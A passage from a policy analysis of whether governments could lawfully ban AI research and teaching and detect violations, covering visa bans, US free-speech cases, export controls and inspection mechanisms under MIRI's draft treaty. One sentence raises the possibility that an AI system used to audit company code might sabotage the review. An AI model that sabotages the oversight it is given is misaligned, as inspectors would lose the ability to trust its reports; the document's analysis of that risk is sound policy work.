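*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examines an earlier period, from 2016 to 2019, when relations between the United States and China worsened. Ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and more likely to go to another English-speaking country. This happened before the proclamation, and some of the students may have stayed away by choice, so the study does not measure the effect of a formal ban. But it suggests that when one country becomes less open,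 many students train in another.

In 2025, the Trump administration said it would revoke the visas of Chinese students in unspecified "critical fields". The Niskanen Center's *How Will Revoking Chinese Student Visas Actually Work* estimated that the plan might affect over half of the roughly 283,000 Chinese and Hong Kong students in the United States. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, found students also applying to Britain, Singapore, Australia and Hong Kong. According to Jiang's *Targeted abroad and shunned at home*, the administration shelved the threat after Trump spoke to Xi Jinping that June.

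Some students can continue the same course from abroad. The PIE News described a fifth-year doctoral student, working on AI in transportation, who visited her family in China, could not get a visa to return, and continued her American course remotely.

A country that excludes foreign students may lose many highly skilled workers. Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2025) projected that a sustained one-third drop in foreign science and engineering graduates from American universities would shrink the country's highly skilled workforce in those fields by over 6%, and by over 11% at doctoral level. The Association of American Universities' *Policy actions against international students* (2026) reports that new foreign enrolments already fell by 17% in 2025–26. American travel bans by nationality also put pressure on enrolments, and Higher Ed Dive notes that the latest ban lists no exception for students.

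None of these rules was designed to slow AI. They could slow it a little if the excluded students found worse supervisors elsewhere, since good supervisors made a large difference to German mathematics students in the 1930s. But most of these students would still become researchers, and might work for a competitor. This would be less of a problem under MIRI's treaty if nearly every country joined. Scher and colleagues list visa bans among the ways to press reluctant countries to join.

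### Limits on teaching anyone

A few American laws restrict teaching students of any nationality, but they depend on other facts about the student or on what the student plans to do. A 1999 law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used in a violent federal crime, or knows that the student plans to use it for one. This does not stop lecturers from teaching chemistry. A similar law for machine learning would hardly affect universities, because prosecutors could rarely show that a lecturer wanted or expected a student to build a dangerous AI.

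The most useful precedent for a teaching ban is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress could make this a crime. The judges reasoned that even harmless help could free up the party's resources for violence, and they did not require proof that the party was about to attack the United States.

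That ruling shows that American courts can accept a ban on teaching even when the danger is indirect and in the future. But the law applied only to teaching done for, or in coordination with, listed foreign groups, so a lecturer could still give the same lesson to anyone else. A broad ban on teaching machine learning mathematics would apply to every student, including the great majority who would never work on frontier AI.

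The Supreme Court has also struck down bans on teaching whole subjects. In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), it overturned the conviction of a teacher who had taught a child to read German. In *Epperson v. Arkansas* (1968), it struck down a ban on teaching evolution in state-funded schools and universities. Neither case settles whether a government could ban a subject for safety reasons. Nebraska had no emergency to justify its ban, and the Court objected to the Arkansas law because its purpose was religious.

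### Nuclear information that is "born secret"

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, information about how to design, make or use nuclear weapons is automatically secret unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the rule applies even to a design worked out by a private citizen who has never seen a government document. It is a crime to share this information with intent to harm the United States or give another country an advantage. If the officials whom Andreessen and Horowitz met did say that the government could classify mathematics, they probably had this law in mind.

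But the Act does not restrict most of physics. A 1954 revision let private companies use some of the secret data to develop nuclear power, and stated that the exchange of ideas was essential to scientific progress. The government has since declassified much more. Universities teach nuclear physics and reactor engineering, so the law is much closer to MIRI's narrow ban than to a broad one.

Only one court has directly decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979, *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had no access to classified documents. He worked out the principles of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and wanted to show that nuclear secrecy stifled debate. The government asked a federal judge to block publication.

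The judge doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Weighing a delay to one article against the risk of nuclear war, he forbade publication in March 1979. The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeal court had ruled, the newspaper *Press Connection* printed a letter by another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

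The case therefore gives supporters of a ban some encouragement, since a judge who feared a catastrophe was willing to stop a magazine from publishing an article for about six months. But other courts do not have to follow his decision, and no higher court has ruled on whether he was right. The order also failed as soon as somebody outside the case published similar material.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) examines whether Congress could pass a similar law for AI research. Alex Mark was not a MIRI employee, but he wrote the report under the supervision of a member of MIRI's technical governance team. MIRI calls it a starting point because the subject is outside the team's expertise. Mark thinks the Atomic Energy Act is a useful model for running such a system, but that enforcing the system against researchers who published anyway could violate the First Amendment.

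Mark also points out that prosecutors often avoid putting leakers on trial because the evidence could reveal more secrets. An AI ban that relied on deterrence would face a similar problem, because to convict a researcher of publishing a dangerous algorithm, the government might have to explain to a jury why the algorithm worked.

An AI version would also be much harder to define. A physicist usually knows when a calculation concerns bomb design, but a researcher improving a medical model might commit a crime before finding out that the method also worked for chatbots.

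### When computer code counts as speech

In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon under its export controls. Putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, along with its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued.

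In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeal court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It found the licensing rules unconstitutional because they let officials refuse or delay such speech without firm time limits or proper court review. But the full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the decision, so the ruling people often cite for "code is speech" is not a binding precedent. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place.

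Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code without a licence, but would need one for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said judges should also consider that code makes computers do things when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

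Later courts have often upheld restrictions aimed at what a program does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for example, a court ruled that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was partly speech, but still let film studios stop a website from distributing it.

Mark argues that courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. He expects less protection for a model's weights, because people don't learn ideas by reading a trillion numbers. If he is right, the government could more easily restrict the release of a finished model than a paper explaining how to train one. That wouldn't help a government ban knowledge, but it would help one that mainly wanted to keep dangerous models out of circulation.

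### Research that export controls leave alone

American export rules can restrict knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, this legally counts as an export to China. Applied strictly, the rule could make a normal university laboratory almost impossible to run.

In 1985, President Reagan signed NSDD-189, a directive that largely prevented this. It covers *fundamental research*, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, such research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify the work if national security requires secrecy. The export rules contain matching exemptions for published information and research intended for publication, and they also exempt what universities teach in their listed courses and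 teaching laboratories. A lecturer can therefore explain the attention mechanism to foreign students without a licence.

A narrow ban could remove this protection from some work that remained legal, because the exemption applies only while researchers are free to publish. If a government allowed a project to continue but forbade publication, the project's results would no longer count as fundamental research. Sharing them with a foreign doctoral student could then require an export licence if the technology was on the control list. Most new computing PhD graduates in the United States hold temporary visas.

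Recent AI controls have also left publication unrestricted. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. It exempted models whose weights were already public and did not restrict papers. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before most companies had to comply. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would go further and prohibit Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese organisations, but it would still allow them to publish and teach at home.

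A president could revoke NSDD-189, and officials could rewrite most of the export exemptions without asking Congress. Researchers could still challenge the new rules in court under the First Amendment.

### What an American ban would have to prove

American courts are especially hostile to *prior restraint*, in which the government stops speech before publication. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said this was acceptable only in exceptional cases, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

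Forty years later, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. It lost six to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark treats those words as the standard an order against AI research would have to meet.

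Most machine learning papers would fall far short of posing an immediate danger. Suppose a paper makes training 10% more efficient. If algorithms improve threefold a year anyway, the paper brings a dangerous system forward by about a month ($\ln 1.1 / \ln 3 = 0.087$ years). Somebody would still need to build that system, probably with thousands of chips. Supporters of a publication ban fear that thousands of such papers add up, but a judge asked to block one of them would have to consider the harm from that paper. It would be even harder to show that a lecture on backpropagation, which textbooks already explain, is an immediate danger.

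The government would have a better case for restricting a rare discovery, such as a method for building superintelligence on a few chips. But it would need convincing evidence that the method worked, and it would be safest to find that out before anyone else did. The transformer would have been a poor candidate for restriction in 2017, because hardly anyone knew how important it would become.

A committee that reviewed papers before publication would also be a prior restraint. Courts sometimes allow such systems if officials decide promptly under clear standards, researchers can appeal to a judge, and the government has to justify each refusal. A rule against research that brings superintelligence "materially closer" might be too vague. A committee that kept its criteria secret, as visa officers can under Proclamation 10043, would probably lose in court.

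Congress could instead let people publish and punish them afterwards. Lawyers generally do not call this prior restraint, but a law that singles out a topic must usually pass *strict scrutiny*, which means the government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing human extinction is a compelling interest if the judge believes the danger is real. In *Holder*, the Court accepted a prediction about future harm, which helps the government's case.

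A broad ban would probably fail on the second requirement, because it would forbid explaining a hospital's risk model or a weather forecast in order to stop a few people from improving frontier AI. A judge would also ask why the government had not tried limiting chips first. A narrow ban would have a much better chance, especially if it covered a short list of findings and the government could explain how each was dangerous.

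In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that the First Amendment should protect most information that could help criminals, since it usually has lawful uses too. But he would allow restrictions on information that could cause extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague. A court that adopted this view would still have to decide whether a particular AI paper could cause harm on that scale.

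Much of the newer legal debate concerns what AI systems produce. Salib, another law professor, argues that the First Amendment should not protect AI outputs, while *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, from the advocacy group TechFreedom, takes the opposite view. Neither position would settle whether courts would uphold a ban on teaching or publishing, because people give the lectures and write the papers.

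The government has more freedom to restrict publication when researchers agree to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a contract that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review, even though his book contained no classified information. Officials could put similar terms in contracts with AI companies and their staff. Congress could also stop funding frontier research at universities. These measures would not affect anyone who refused the contract or did not need the money, but they would face far fewer legal objections than a criminal ban on speech.

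Any of the compulsory schemes would probably need a new law. Mark finds that no federal agency currently has the authority to classify AI research in general, and the Supreme Court has become less willing to let agencies stretch old laws to cover major new questions. Two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a public comment period of 30 to 60 days could then delay the detailed rules by up to eight months. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it would roughly double in that time. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, and rules on military or foreign affairs can already skip the comment period.

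Signing MIRI's treaty would not remove the constitutional problem. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that an international agreement cannot give the government powers that the Constitution forbids. The United States could promise to stop people from publishing banned research, only for its own courts to block enforcement. Controls on chips and large training runs would be safer from constitutional challenge, because they mainly restrict what people do with computers.

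Mark wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential as clearly as that of nuclear weapons. Serious accidents or attacks involving AI would make judges more receptive to suppressing publication, as fear of nuclear war did in 1979. But the government would still have to connect the danger to the information it wanted to suppress.

### Europe and China

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and academic freedom, and Germany's constitution also protects teaching by name. A government can restrict these rights by law if the restriction is proportionate, meaning it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. European judges would therefore weigh the danger against the loss of freedom, without starting from the strong American presumption against prior restraint.

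The EU's highest court enforced these rights in 2020, when it ruled that Hungary had violated academic freedom with a law that forced the Central European University to move most of its teaching abroad. The EU's AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, and its export rules exempt basic research and information already in the public domain. European courts might uphold a narrow ban if governments could show that chip limits alone would not work, but a broad ban would face the same problem as in America because it would restrict so much harmless teaching.

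China's constitution also guarantees freedom of scientific research, but its courts cannot strike down laws that violate this freedom. The government can classify research, control what journals print and restrict travel. In early 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information.

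The Chinese government could therefore ban teaching or publishing with much less legal difficulty than the US government. It is currently expanding AI education. Since September 2025, schools in Beijing have had to give pupils at least eight hours of AI lessons a year, starting in primary school.

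## Whether forbidden research could be detected

Even if a ban on AI research were lawful, a government would have to find the people who ignored it. MIRI's proposed limits on training runs depend on large data centres being hard to hide. Research leaves fewer traces, and many of them look just like those of lawful work.

### Why research is harder to watch than a data centre

A data centre needs a building, a power supply and cooling. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could install cameras there, measure power and heat, and rerun some of the computing to check that the operator had described it honestly. The treaty is partly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world and monitors them with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

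Forbidden research would be hard to detect because a mathematician can work out a better training method on paper and test it on a small machine. Barnett found that eight H100 chips would have been enough for about half of the innovations he studied. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher of MIRI writes that he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

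Even if inspectors found the research, they might not know what it was for, since a method meant for a medical model may also improve a chatbot. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's proposed treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledged that compliance would be hard to check because benign AI is hard to tell from dangerous AI.

If AI systems take over much of the research, inspectors will have to look for programs as well as people. Programs are easy to copy, and small ones run on home computers. Watching experts would then achieve little, because a secret project would need only chips. But people would object less to close monitoring of an AI system than of a person.

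### What would give researchers away

Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough that an agency could plausibly stay in touch with them. Many ideas work in small tests but fail in large ones, so a secret group would probably eventually need a larger, more visible computing cluster.

A discovery also has to be used before it can produce a dangerous system. Scher proposes that inspectors, or their software, read the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods that nobody knew before the treaty. A secret group might invent a method on a few chips, but it could not use that method in the largest data centres without showing it to an inspector. This check would miss a group that had its own large data centre.

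Scher expects most people to obey the law. He informally guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If Anyone Builds It is more optimistic, suggesting 99.9% deterrence. If progress without a ban would be threefold a year and depends on the square root of the amount of research, the margin between the treaty's two FLOP limits would last 13 years with 10% of the research continuing, as calculated earlier, and 42 years with 1%. Scher calls his guess speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is, so weak detection could push the figure above 10%.

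### What the draft treaty would set up

Article VIII of the treaty lists the forbidden research, and Article IX covers how to check that nobody does it. Each country would assign an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and explain the rules to them, punish violations, and run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. Someone who found a much cheaper training method while improving a medical model could then report it without publishing it. But the draft doesn't promise immunity, so some people would probably keep quiet.

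Countries would not trust each other's agencies to be strict, so American and Chinese officials could interview researchers anywhere in the treaty area, with the researchers' own governments watching for misconduct. The treaty's officials could also track where former AI researchers work, and place American and Chinese auditors inside organisations whose lawful work closely resembles banned research.

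Article X adds inspections of suspected sites. A country would have to open a site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. It would be hard to empty a data centre in that time, but easy to get rid of papers. The treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse its short-notice inspections, but no country has ever used them.

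### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 mechanisms but does not recommend all of them. Most fall into the six kinds in this table. A few, such as teaching researchers the rules, only support the others.

| Kind | What it could catch | Cost in privacy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and violations inside known companies | Low | Ready now |
| Interviews and lie detection | Researchers hiding their work | Moderate, since innocent people must answer too | Interviews are ready, but lie detectors are unreliable |
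| Searches and inspections | Notes, code and chips at a suspected site | High for the people searched | Familiar to the police, but international warrants would need new rules |
| Intelligence work and stings | Secret state projects, suspicious hiring, and purchases or rentals of chips | High, and mostly invisible to those watched | Ready now |
| Oversight of known organisations, including code review | Banned work hidden among lawful projects | High for staff, lower if software does the checking | Auditors and record-keeping are ready, while AI code review needs more work |
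| Checks on chips and AI models | Banned experiments, and AI systems doing banned research | Potentially low if automated | Mostly needs years of research or better tools |

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. MIRI notes that protecting whistleblowers requires no new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and void any contract that forbids them to speak.

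Whistleblowing works best against large groups. If each member has a 1% chance of reporting a project in a given year, the chance that somebody reports it is 87% for a group of 200 but only 5% for a group of five. A government could also lower the chance of a report by choosing loyal staff and frightening them.

Interviews would help mainly by producing leads. Suppose officials tested 70,000 people, roughly the number who attend the top AI conferences, and that 1% of them were doing banned research. A lie detector that caught 80% of the guilty and wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent would flag about 7,500 people, more than 90% of them innocent. Scher concedes that polygraphs have not proved reliable for screening, but thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look.

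Intelligence agencies could search bank records for payments to rent chips or hire staff, or read what researchers publish, as the IAEA already does with nuclear science. Some offenders would publish openly because they believed in the work. Careful offenders would be harder to find than the builders of a nuclear weapon, because chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research that take up much space.

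For companies that register with the treaty's officials, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read all their code, experiment logs and research documents, and would tell inspectors only whether it had found a violation. The inspectors would still need proof that all the code had been checked. They would also have to trust the AI system, even though staff might trick it or it might sabotage the review itself. The alternatives include monitoring software on every work computer and secure rooms without personal phones. Intrusive oversight has a precedent in nuclear power, even if these measures sound extreme for a software company. The US nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

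Banned research on hardware would be easier to spot, because only a few companies sell the software for designing advanced chips and only a handful of factories can make the chips.

Checks on the chips themselves are the least mature. MIRI reports some progress on telling whether a processor is training a model from its power and memory use, without reading the data. But it is harder to tell a banned experiment from a permitted one. Officials could instead let chips run only approved AI models. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

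Scher is uncertain how easy all this would be. He regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, especially if AI can do most of the research before a treaty begins. He also warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. That risk is greatest for intelligence work and searches, which would also be a large part of the effort against secret projects.

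### Would controls as light as nuclear inspections be enough?

In a LessWrong discussion he started in 2026, Adam Scholl argued that somebody could in principle train a superintelligence on a laptop. He thinks training is so inefficient for now that controls about as light as the IAEA's, such as a ban on AI data centres or powerful chips, might seriously slow progress. But he expects superintelligence to arrive eventually unless governments adopt much more intrusive controls.

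One critic replied that laptops would not become this dangerous for more than a century if governments halted research on more efficient algorithms and, if necessary, improvements in chips. Governments could use that time to develop computers that protect their owners' privacy but block dangerous programs. The critic pointed out that phones and game consoles already run only approved software.

Another participant guessed that a powerful future laptop might do $10^{15}$ operations a second and a large future training cluster $10^{23}$, which is 100 million times as many. By a rough calculation, algorithms that improve threefold a year would make up that difference in 17 years. If a research ban held the improvement to 1.2-fold a year, it would take 101 years.

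The critic thought that light enforcement could achieve this. People in neighbouring areas of computer science could work undisturbed, but anyone who tried to release a paper on, for example, doubling the efficiency of training would get a visit from the authorities. If efficiency triples each year, a doubling equals about seven and a half months of progress. The critic expected such visits to end most large-scale investment within a country but was less confident about other countries. The critic was about 85% confident that stopping industrial-scale investment would be enough, because independent researchers would not get there soon.

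The claim about investment is plausible, since companies need shareholders, staff and chips, and cannot easily raise billions for an illegal product. The claim about independent researchers is more doubtful. One participant expected the visits to slow the core research only a little, while greatly slowing the products and demonstrations that might warn the public. Another thought theorists might find a far more efficient kind of AI without needing much computing power. Many more people would want to do AI research alone than to improve nuclear weapons, so stopping them would require more restrictions on speech. The critic granted that a sudden breakthrough in efficiency was the main danger to the plan, and that it might be worth giving up substantial civil liberties to guard against one.

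### Laser enrichment

The critic had claimed that the IAEA already restricts research into making nuclear weapons more cheaply. Another participant countered with laser enrichment, which uses finely tuned light to separate the kind of uranium needed for bombs from the rest. A very cheap version would make secret weapons programmes much harder to detect, yet as far as this participant knew, the basic research is legal everywhere. The participant's doctoral supervisor had published a book in the 1980s with a chapter on the methods and on directions for future work, without mentioning the danger. The participant thought, with low confidence, that the authorities would step in only when somebody tried to build a working system.

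The available history mostly fits that description. Hudson Institute's *From Rags to Enriches* recounts that the IAEA discovered secret laser enrichment experiments in Iran, which had got further than Iran at first admitted. Iran's secrecy about the experiments broke its safeguards agreement with the agency. In the United States, a company received a licence in 2012 to pursue a commercial laser enrichment plant, according to *SILEX*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

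Officials therefore mostly control uranium and equipment and leave the science alone. The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* notes that an order for parts used only in one laser process would raise suspicion. But NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* warns that many of the lasers are also used in medicine and industry, and that a plant could fit inside a warehouse. No very cheap method has appeared yet, so nobody knows how well inspections would work against one.

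The example weakens the case for restricting AI research with nuclear-style inspections, because a new algorithm may need only ordinary computers, while a new laser design still needs uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the nuclear analogy flawed in general because AI has so many ordinary uses. That objection is stronger against a broad ban than against a limit on the largest data centres, which are scarce and visible, much like enrichment plants.

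### Stigma

Scholl's critic relied heavily on stigma. Few people work on nuclear weapons in their spare time, partly because their friends would be appalled. A similar stigma around AI research would deter investors as well as the researchers whom supporters of a broad ban have in mind, so the authorities would have fewer people to visit. The critic doubted that this stigma would develop by default. But a public willing to accept IAEA-style controls on AI would probably already disapprove of the research, which would make the controls easier to enforce.

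Another participant described how stigma might affect a professor working on general-purpose AI. Newspapers would condemn the work, students would protest and avoid the professor's classes, colleagues would shun the professor, and the government would cut the professor's grants, all without the police having to get involved. Stigma could therefore reduce teaching without a teaching ban, and American courts could do little about it unless the government was behind the pressure.

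Scientists have sometimes accepted limits on dangerous work without a law. Scher and colleagues cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain experiments with recombinant DNA. AI researchers disagree about the danger much more than the biologists did, and far more money is at stake. Some capable people would probably also carry on with a clear conscience, because it is easier to believe that superintelligence would be wonderful than to believe the same of a pandemic.

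According to a passage that havequick posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, people who thought AI development evil would watch their friends, relatives and neighbours and report offenders, so governments would not have to monitor all computer research. This would cost the state little, but most neighbours can't tell frontier research from a hospital's risk model, and they would sometimes report the wrong person. These controls would also weaken if the stigma against AI development faded.

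### Classrooms, journals, companies and private individuals

A government could find and close openly advertised machine learning courses with almost no surveillance, because timetables are public and hundreds of students may hear each lecture. Keeping the same material out of statistics or weather forecasting courses would be much harder, because someone with technical training would have to sit in on them. Private tutoring and conversations with a downloaded chatbot would be harder still to stop. None of Scher's 28 mechanisms targets classroom teaching, which makes sense for a narrow ban that would leave most courses open.

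Journals and conferences would be the easiest places to watch, because authors want readers and officials can read whatever the public can. But by the time officials found a forbidden paper, thousands of people might already have copied it. Officials could prevent this only by reviewing papers before publication, which in the United States would face constitutional objections to prior restraint.

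Companies have the most to inspect, including offices, payrolls, chips and written records, and they have many employees who might report a violation. Most also want to stay within the law. Oversight would intrude on their staff, but it would affect far fewer people than watching everyone who has studied machine learning. A secret government laboratory could be exposed in many of the same ways, but the state that runs it also controls the local police and can keep inspectors out.

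Officials may find no sign of a private individual working with a notebook and a few chips until that person publishes, recruits somebody or needs more computing power. To catch such people earlier, a government would have to monitor private conversations and home computers. Scher expects isolated researchers to make progress slowly, or through an entirely new kind of AI, if at all. A government that agreed with him could leave most of them alone and concentrate on companies and large clusters. But if a few theorists could find a way to train superintelligence on a laptop, they would be the hardest people to catch as well as the most important.
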